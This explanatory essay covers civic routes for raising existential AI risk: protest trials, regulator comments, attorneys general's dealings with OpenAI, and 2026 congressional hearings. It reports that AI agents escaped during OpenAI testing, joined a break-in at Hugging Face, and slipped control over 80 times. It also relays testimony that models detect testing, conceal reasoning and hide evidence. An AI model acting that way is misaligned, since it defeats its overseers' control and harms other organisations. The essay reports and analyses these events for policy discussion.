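After Kaufmyn's conviction, the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jury had rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". That is a strong description of people sitting outside a closed office. The prosecutor at the trial of protesters who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge over Gaza made a more careful version of the argument, which separated motive from intent. Mission Local (2026) reported that the prosecutor accepted that the protesters may have wanted to stop a genocide but said they intended to stop traffic.

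Prosecutors are right to worry about how far this defence would extend. Opponents of abortion have pleaded necessity after blockading clinics, and American courts have generally rejected the plea. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure cancer could chain Stop AI's doors shut and argue that delaying AI kills people. If juries decided such cases by sympathy, only protesters with unpopular causes would be punished.

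The protesters answer that normal politics has failed and time is short. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". People may use force against someone holding a real gun without first trying political means. The companies did ignore the 2023 call for a pause, and no American law forbade them to build superintelligence.

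But an option can still be open even if it hasn't worked yet. In February 2025 nobody had asked a court to stop the development of more capable AI, and few legislators had given the subject much thought. Kaufmyn said after the trial that Stop AI would now concentrate on City Hall, because politicians are "the ones that need to stop those companies". Under current law, the prosecution has the stronger argument. That supports a conviction, but it doesn't necessarily justify keeping jurors from hearing why a defendant acted.

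### What the protesters gained and what they paid

Some activists think a conviction can help their cause more than an acquittal. Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing* (2025) discusses this idea in connection with Direct Action Everywhere, whose members film themselves taking sick animals from farms and publish the footage. In 2025 a judge refused to let one member, Zoe Rosenberg, argue necessity, but the group still had its videos. Stop AI has much less to show, because its protest footage is of a locked door.

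Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, but her jailing attracted far more attention. In August 2026 she spoke by telephone from her cell to the national news programme Democracy Now!, whose segment *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* called her the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI development. She said that AI might kill everyone, but spent more of her short statement on surveillance, unemployment, suicides and the war in Gaza. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI then explained superintelligence to the audience at length.

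This kind of trial informs the public poorly, even when the judge gives the defence wide latitude. OpenAI is not a party, so nobody in the courtroom has to defend building superintelligence. The prosecutor only needs to prove trespass and has little reason to call an expert to challenge Russell, so the jury may hear expert testimony from only one side.

A few people bear the legal consequences. Kaufmyn waited almost eighteen months between her arrest and her week in jail, and she now has a criminal record. Her co-defendant Guido Reichstadter was held without bail in December 2025 after police arrested him at another OpenAI protest, which a judge's order had barred him from attending. The valve turner in North Dakota received a year in prison for an act that cost a company much more than a blocked door. Kaufmyn was 69 and retired, and said she wasn't worried. After a conviction, a younger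 protester could lose a job, and someone who isn't a citizen could lose the right to stay in the country.

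## Bringing the question to regulators and attorneys general

Anyone can write to a regulator, even if they haven't lost money or broken a law. Sending a comment or complaint is free, and the law sometimes requires officials to answer it. But officials rarely have to say whether anyone should build superintelligence, because an agency has only the powers that statutes give it, and no American statute lets an agency decide that.

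### Four ways in

| Way in | What the agency must do in return | What keeps survival risk out |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft rule | Respond, if the comment is significant | The draft sets the subject |
| Answer a request for information | Nothing | The agency chooses the questions |
| Petition for a new rule | Decide, and give brief reasons for a refusal | The agency needs the power to make the rule |
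| Complain to an official who can investigate | Usually nothing | The official needs a law that someone may have broken |

Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has usually required federal agencies to put binding rules through public notice and comment. An agency must answer significant comments, roughly those that would be a reason to change the rule if they were right. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably failed to answer one such comment properly. Commenters had asked whether the rule would still make sense if some states dropped out.

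A warning that AI may kill everyone is important in the ordinary sense, but it is not significant to a draft rule about, for example, the format of safety reports, because the agency could agree with the warning fully and still leave the rule unchanged.

Before drafting anything, an agency may publish a request for information, which is a list of questions for the public. These questions are often broader, so commenters have more room to write about extinction. But officials don't have to respond to the answers, and a commenter they ignore has nothing to challenge in court.

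The 1946 act also lets any interested person petition an agency to make a rule. This worked for climate change, but it took ten years, and many forecasters expect superintelligence sooner than that. In 1999 a group of campaigners petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, partly because it thought regulation was unwise. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court told the agency to base its reasons on the statute instead of its own policy preferences. The agency formally found that the gases endangered the public in December 2009.

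Complaints usually go to a state's attorney general, its chief law officer, who can demand documents from a company and sue it without having lost money. The attorney general can ignore a complaint without explaining why. In California, someone who thinks a charity is misusing its assets can also ask the attorney general for relator status, which is permission to sue on the public's behalf.

### What an agency has no power to decide

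The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and a petitioner could argue that building superintelligence is unfair because it could kill people. That argument would probably fail because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political significance. Banning a technology in which investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars would surely qualify. An agency may therefore be legally correct to respond to even a thousand comments about extinction by saying they are outside the scope of the rule.

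Export-control officials have power over AI, as their order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. But Congress has exempted export controls from notice-and-comment requirements, so these officials can act without consulting the public.

State procedure can give the public more rights than federal procedure does. A California agency must summarise every objection to a draft rule and explain how it changed the rule in response or why it didn't. It must act on a petition within 30 days. If it has not scheduled a public hearing on a draft rule, anyone can make it hold one by asking at least 15 days before the comment period closes. A campaigner who wants a hearing may therefore have a better chance of getting one from a California agency than from a federal one, provided the state agency has a relevant rule to write.

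### How two attorneys general came to negotiate over AI safety

The main example of officials questioning a frontier developer about safety arose under charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When it proposed to restructure, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could ask whether the new structure would serve that mission.

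In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is registered elsewhere. Neither power concerns AI, and neither would have let the two officials question Google or Meta in the same way. The powers also gave the officials little reason to ask whether anyone should build AGI, since OpenAI's mission concerns who benefits from it.

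Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton, sent both attorneys general an open letter opposing the plan.

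On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits Jennings and Bonta. The campaigners probably helped, although ten days later OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

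The two offices negotiated the rest in private. Bonta described a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, and Bonta's office dated its agreement 27 October. Neither office published a draft for comment. California law requires the attorney general to hold at least one public meeting before deciding on a nonprofit hospital's sale to a business, but that requirement did not apply to OpenAI.

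### What OpenAI promised

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several terms on safety, and Jennings obtained largely the same ones in return for her letter of non-objection:

- When directors of the business decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
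- The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The business must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

Senior managers must also meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up control of the business or change its mission.

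These terms settle who decides about safety but not how safe OpenAI has to be. The memorandum sets no limit on acceptable risk and doesn't mention extinction. Teenagers are the only people it singles out for protection from AI. Bonta accepted the deal "expressly and solely" on the basis of what OpenAI had told his office, although he reserved the right to object if the company had left out important facts.

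Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the business, a share then worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. That stake gives the nonprofit a lot of money for good causes, but also a strong financial reason not to delay the company's products.

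### What the public could not see

Outsiders have had trouble finding out whether the safety terms work. A report by Not For Private Gain (2026) lists what was still not public in September 2026. OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the safety committee a right of approval over the business, or the agreement on the staff and resources the nonprofit receives. Nothing was public about its meetings with the attorneys general. The first annual report had not appeared, but it was not yet due.

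The best public information about the committee came from the trial in Musk's lawsuit, where Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California kept the attorneys general's decisions from the jury in that trial.

The break-in at Hugging Face tested the arrangement nine months after it began. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity by AI agents with a test they were running, but advised that stopping it "was not required". About 700 agents later took part in the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The committee's power to stop a release would not have helped, because the agents escaped during testing. Its broader right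 to approve safety decisions might have helped, but only someone who has read the secret contract could say.

The campaigners are not neutral. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the report, is the LASST lawyer whose group sued OpenAI that same month. But much of the report's case rests on what OpenAI has not published, and readers can easily check whether a document is public.

OpenAI met one of the outstanding terms on 9 September, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the business's. His appointment brought the number of nonprofit directors who are not also on the business's board to two of eleven, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which calls this "the bare minimum".

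### From negotiation to a lawsuit

After the break-in, attorneys general began using their powers to compel evidence. In August, fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Delaware also served one, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

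On 16 November Bonta sued. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, as the four nonprofits had four days earlier. The suit is about careless testing, not whether superintelligence should exist, but it mentions recursive self-improvement and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One of the defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that the attorneys general had relied on to supervise the business.

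According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the dispute yet, but anyone can read the complaint and OpenAI's answer to it, unlike what was said in a year of private meetings.

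### Whether governments listen

The evidence on ordinary consultations is discouraging. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three governments that had asked the public about AI and published the comments. They grouped the commenters, checked how officials had publicised each consultation, and looked for evidence that the comments had changed anything.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
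|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | National plan for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 were public |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36%) |
| What changed | Officials did not show any effect | Final plan kept the draft's structure and content | Officials linked a temporary expert group to the comments |

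That is about one comment for every million Americans and one for every 50,000 Australians. The US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Colombia's ministry published its final plan six days after comments closed. It told the researchers that its staff had carefully analysed and used the comments, but the researchers could find no marked changes.

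A consultation collects reasons, and one person can supply a good one, so the low participation matters less than the fact that officials seldom explained what they did with the reasons they received. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had been responsive.

That seems unfair to Australia, which traced some of its measures to particular submissions. The method also misses influence that officials didn't record. The US agency recommended against restricting downloadable models for the time being. Many anonymous commenters had supported such models, but nobody can tell whether their comments affected the recommendation.

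Receiving more comments doesn't guarantee that officials will give them more consideration. In February 2025 the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should include and received more than 10,000 comments, about thirty times as many as the 2024 consultation. In its request, the White House assumed that the United States should keep its dominance in AI, so anyone who thought that nobody should build superintelligence had to begin by rejecting that premise. The plan, published that July, recommended more research on how to control AI and tests of frontier models for national security risks. Some safety groups had asked for both, but the plan didn't explain which comments officials had accepted or why they had rejected the others.

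The European Union has addressed loss of control explicitly. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice sets out how they can do this. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote three drafts of the code between September 2024 and March 2025 and sought comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The final version, published in July 2025, requires every company that signs the safety chapter to assess the risk of people losing control of a model, and bars them from going ahead with the model if the risk is unacceptable.

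A participant who wrote about loss of control could therefore expect the drafters to treat the comment as relevant, which was rarely true in Washington. But people had to apply to take part, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers got separate workshops with the drafters. The code also lets each developer define how much risk is acceptable. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

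### What developers now have to disclose

Commenters can make a stronger case if they know what the companies know, and several states now require some disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The definition covers models that help make biological weapons or escape their developers' control. Large frontier developers must:

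- publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger

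New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a law of the same type enacted in Illinois.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a public hearing on what developers disclose. In California, the summaries about internal models and the incident reports are confidential, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Companies can also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. Senator Scott Wiener, the main author of SB 53, borrowed its "trust, but verify" approach from experts advising the governor (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi,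 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but accepts that California still needs stronger evaluation, fuller incident reports and an answer to recursive self-improvement.

California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, its first big test, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and that the technology industry's lobbyists then helped to weaken SB 53.

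Punishing developers for breaking their own published plans may also encourage them to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate plan to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain points out that the new plan omits a commitment, made in OpenAI's older, voluntary plan, to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger.

### How to recognise an empty consultation

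An organiser can invite comments without intending to use them. Some warning signs are visible before anyone writes a word:

- The questions assume that the main decision has been made, as the White House's did.
- The comment period lasts days, or the final text is due almost as soon as it ends.
- Companies have private meetings with the drafters while everyone else fills in a form.
- The organiser doesn't promise to publish the comments or reply to them.

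None of these proves bad faith. A short deadline may reflect a real emergency, and drafters need to talk to developers to understand their systems. Afterwards, the best test is whether officials can name something they changed because of a comment, or give a reason for rejecting a serious objection.

### Writing a comment that an agency has to answer

A good comment connects existential risk to a decision the agency has the power to make. For example, a state office might propose that developers report only incidents in which someone is injured. If a commenter writes that superintelligence could kill everyone and the state should ban it, the office can reply that it has no power to impose a ban.

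A better comment would point out that the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so under the draft rule the office might never have heard of it. The commenter could quote the part of the statute that makes the office responsible for dealing with loss of control, attach Hugging Face's public account of the attack, and suggest new wording that covers any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. The office could still reject the change, but it would have to explain why, and a court could review the explanation.

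Sending the same letter ten thousand times adds little legal weight, because the agency has to answer each point only once and may use AI to group identical comments. Ten letters that each raise a different problem with the draft are more useful. For example, a scientist might show that a proposed safety test misses deception, and a hospital manager might describe what an escaped AI agent could do to patient records.

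The same approach works for a complaint to an attorney general. The campaigners who wrote about OpenAI in April 2025 argued that a particular charity was about to break its legal promises, which Bonta and Jennings had the power to investigate. They didn't ask anyone to ban AGI. Anyone who learns of a critical safety incident in California can also report it directly to the Office of Emergency Services.

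Commenters should keep a copy of what they sent and proof that it arrived before the deadline. If the agency's final rule ends up in court, judges will usually refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised while comments were open.

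## Hearings, inquiries and debates in legislatures

Legislatures can change the law, which regulators can only apply. The US Congress could ban superintelligence, allow it on conditions, or create an agency with the power to decide. Its members are easy to interest in the subject. Over a few days in September 2026, dozens of them called for urgent action. They have been much slower to examine the question closely enough to reach an answer.

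### How a question gets a hearing

Congress does most of its work in committees. Each committee's chair belongs to the majority party and decides what the committee will discuss, so anyone who wants a hearing on superintelligence has to persuade a chair or someone the chair listens to.

Bills also go to a committee, and most never leave it. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres, went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, does not have to hold a hearing on it. In the House, members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but they need 218 signatures, a majority of the chamber.

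The committee chair picks most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually picks one or two. The public has no right to testify, but anyone can send the committee a written statement and ask a member to put it in the official record.

Some committee chairs make witnesses swear to tell the truth, as in Tech Policy Press' transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. A committee can subpoena a witness who refuses to come, and ignoring the subpoena can lead to prosecution, though the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges.

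Most inquiries start with a letter. In April 2026 two House committees began writing to American companies that use Chinese AI models, and Quartz (2026) reports that the first two recipients, Anysphere and Airbnb, both held discussions with the committees. Companies tend to answer such letters because they know a subpoena could follow.

At the hearing, each witness usually gets five minutes to speak and each member gets five minutes to ask questions. With four witnesses and eight members, that makes an hour:

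4 × 5 + 8 × 5 = 60 minutes

Each member has five minutes to question witnesses, after which a line of questioning ends unless another member continues it. If a member asks all four witnesses how likely extinction is and each takes a minute to answer, one minute remains to ask how they know. By comparison, each side in Musk's trial had 24 hours to present its case.

In practice, an hour of hearing often leaves less time for questions, because the chair normally makes an opening statement, as in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, and members can spend their own five minutes on a speech. House committees may vote to question a witness for longer, up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. A committee that wanted to test a safety claim properly would vote for this extra time.

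Members can also send written questions after a hearing, and the answers go into the published record, often months later. Company lawyers usually draft these answers, so they contain few surprises. But a precise question, such as how many times a company has delayed a model for safety reasons, is harder to evade in writing than at a hearing when a senator's time is nearly up.

Members can also speak outside committees, on the floor of the chamber. Sanders did so in early December 2026, calling AI a "national emergency", as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Nobody has to reply to a floor speech, and few colleagues may be present.

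### September 2026 in Congress

The busiest month so far began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on social media that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Some current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

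Members of both parties reacted within days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build in a human-operated "kill switch". Cruz said that he was drafting a law on catastrophic AI risks with the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Senators from both parties also sent OpenAI separate demands for information about the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to spend some of that time on a data centre bill.

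Those who doubted the warnings did not testify either. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that the warnings were little more than fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-crafted tweets. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. In a hearing, someone could have asked Michael which step of the argument he rejected, and asked Coxon what he had seen in four months at Anthropic that outsiders had not.

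Sanders arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. A closed briefing lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it leaves no public record. This one also had no speaker known for doubting the danger. In the spring, Sanders had held a more open panel on Capitol Hill with Tegmark, David Krueger and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Pekingnology published an account of what they said.

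On 23 September, the day before President Trump was to meet President Xi at the White House, Representative Ro Khanna held an unofficial hearing on a US-China agreement about AI, which news reports called a House hearing. Khanna was the ranking member, the senior minority-party member, of the House committee on competition with China. Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) had announced a "virtual hearing" that he would convene himself. Minority members often hold these "shadow hearings" when the chair won't take up their subject. Minority members had held another on human rights in China the week before, according to Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Select Committee and Congressional Executive Commission on China Ranking Members* (2026).

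A shadow hearing has no subpoena power, and the majority can ignore it. The full committee's official hearing that month was about import controls. The committee's Republican chair wanted Trump to make no concessions to Xi and to tighten technology restrictions, The Straits Times reports in *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026).

Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, was a witness at Khanna's event. She argued that good governance doesn't slow innovation and cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had escalated into crises, according to Revell (2026), in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*. Khanna went much further at a shadow hearing, apparently this one, where he proposed a treaty that would require global pauses on recursive self-improvement and AGI, mandatory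 kill switches and audits, and verification that China was complying.

On 29 September Khanna wrote to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. He asked whether they were working on self-improving AI or superintelligence, how they would shut down a system that escaped human control, and whether they would admit independent inspectors. Every frontier developer should have to answer these questions. But the three companies had already missed his 22 September deadline for responding to an earlier request that they slow down, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Khanna could not compel them to answer. He also asked the US director of national intelligence for two assessments, one on whether the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI, and one on how well Chinese leaders understand the danger. The assessments may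 produce more information, though perhaps not in public.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The next day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired an official Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks".

*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains the full text of the forecaster's five-minute statement. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to superintelligence by automating their own research, and put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Humans would then, he said, resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was happening. He added that misaligned systems would become harder to detect, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, reveal less of their reasoning in writing, and are getting good enough at hacking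 to hide evidence.

Kokotajlo recommended far more transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed METR's staff six days on the premises, which Kokotajlo compared to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also recommended cutting the share of computing power that the two companies spend on AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10%. This proposal is more specific than most calls to slow down, and an inspector could check whether the companies had complied.

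METR's president, Chris Painter, focused on what researchers had already observed. He said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) that policymakers needed reliable facts about AI systems. The law professor Paul Ohm discussed whether existing law would make developers pay for damage. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley wanted a simple rule: "if you break it, you pay for it". Senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead.

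No one from OpenAI testified, so the senators could hear about what had gone wrong at the company only from people outside it. Hawley said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation. Many AI executives had been in Washington the day before the hearing, when Trump announced the White House accord on safety, under which their companies would "self-police", according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026).

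The hearing led to a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The bill puts Hawley at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability is a sensible response to hacking because it gives companies a reason to prevent further attacks, but it works badly for extinction because no one would be left to sue or pay damages.

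Khanna held another shadow hearing in early December. The three witnesses included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Khanna repeated his call for a global pause but also said America had to stay ahead, because it could not regulate AI if the best models were Chinese. He accepted that a full treaty would not happen soon with Trump in office, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

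### Why hearings seldom reach a conclusion

Congress had been hearing warnings like these for three years. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned extinction as one of several dangers and said action was urgent (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*). A year later, former employees of OpenAI and Google testified before another Senate panel (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). When Coxon wrote his post, Congress had still not passed a law limiting what frontier developers could build.

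Jurisdiction is part of the problem, because each committee covers a few subjects and none covers whether humanity should build superintelligence. Hawley's subcommittee deals with disasters, the District of Columbia and the census, so its hearing was about attacks on the homeland. In September, some members proposed a select committee on AI, but others worried it would take work from their own committees.

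A chair can also choose a topic that assumes the answer. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. Members of both parties agreed with the title. Representative Zach Nunn called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation", according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

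Some witnesses raised superintelligence anyway. Mark Beall described a race of "humanity against time" to avoid losing control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more guarded. The blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions* praises much of what Clark told the members but complains that he repeatedly passed up chances to tell them important things. Company witnesses have to think about customers, regulators and investors, and five minutes of questions is rarely enough to get them to speak more openly.

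Witness lists often follow party lines. In September 2025 a House subcommittee discussed whether federal law should override state AI laws, and all three witnesses the Republicans invited supported the idea, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). This can still produce a good argument if each side invites its strongest witness and the witnesses answer each other, but more often each member questions the witnesses friendly to their own side.

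Sceptics of extinction risk have also testified. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known critic of such fears, appeared before a Senate committee in September 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Hearing Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*), two months after Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to a different committee. Senators heard both sides without having to decide between them, because a committee can end a hearing without writing a report, as most do.

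### Inquiries and petitions in Britain and Canada

British parliamentary committees more often have to reach a conclusion. A select committee picks a subject, invites written evidence from anyone, questions witnesses over several months and publishes a report. Members of all parties usually try to agree on the text, and the government is expected to reply within two months.

In January 2023 two Oxford researchers, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, told the House of Commons science committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The committee didn't endorse their warning, but its interim report that August included the "existential challenge" as the last of twelve challenges for governing AI.

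In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly unlikely to within ten. The three-year prediction will probably prove correct, since that period is nearly over. The ten-year prediction looks much less reliable now that some forecasters expect superintelligence well before 2034. Written conclusions like these may prove wrong, but they let the public see what a committee believed and ask it to reconsider.

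The Lords also debated advanced AI in July 2023, on a motion by the engineer Lord Ravensdale that the House "takes note" of its development and risks. A government minister has to reply to a debate like this, whereas no one has to reply to a speech in the US Senate. But a motion to take note allows members to discuss extinction without voting on what to do about it.

Canada's House of Commons examined the subject while considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill introduced in 2022 that would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. Bengio told the industry committee in February 2024 that superhuman AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years, and urged MPs to pass a law quickly. The bill lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, before MPs had finished working on it.

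Petitions give ordinary people a more direct way in, and the rules differ a lot:

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a government reply | None guarantees one | 10,000 signatures | 500 signatures online or 25 on paper, and an MP's support |
| Threshold for considering a debate | None | 100,000 signatures | None |
| Reply to a committee's report | No general duty | Expected within two months | Within 120 days if the committee asks |

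One British petition, citing Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction, asked the government to hold an urgent citizens' assembly on AI and enact all its recommendations. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, less than 1% of the number needed for a reply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. In Canada, 85 signatures would have been too few for an online petition but more than enough for a paper one, if an MP had agreed to present it. The low count probably reflects limited publicity more than British opinion, since most British people never saw the petition.

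### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026, before Coxon's warning, and unveiled its details on the day of Khanna's first shadow hearing on AI. According to Common Dreams, Sanders argued that AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control, so society would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced.

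The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. It is either:

- an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so
- an AI system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government

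Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet department had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval before deploying their most advanced systems. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve it.

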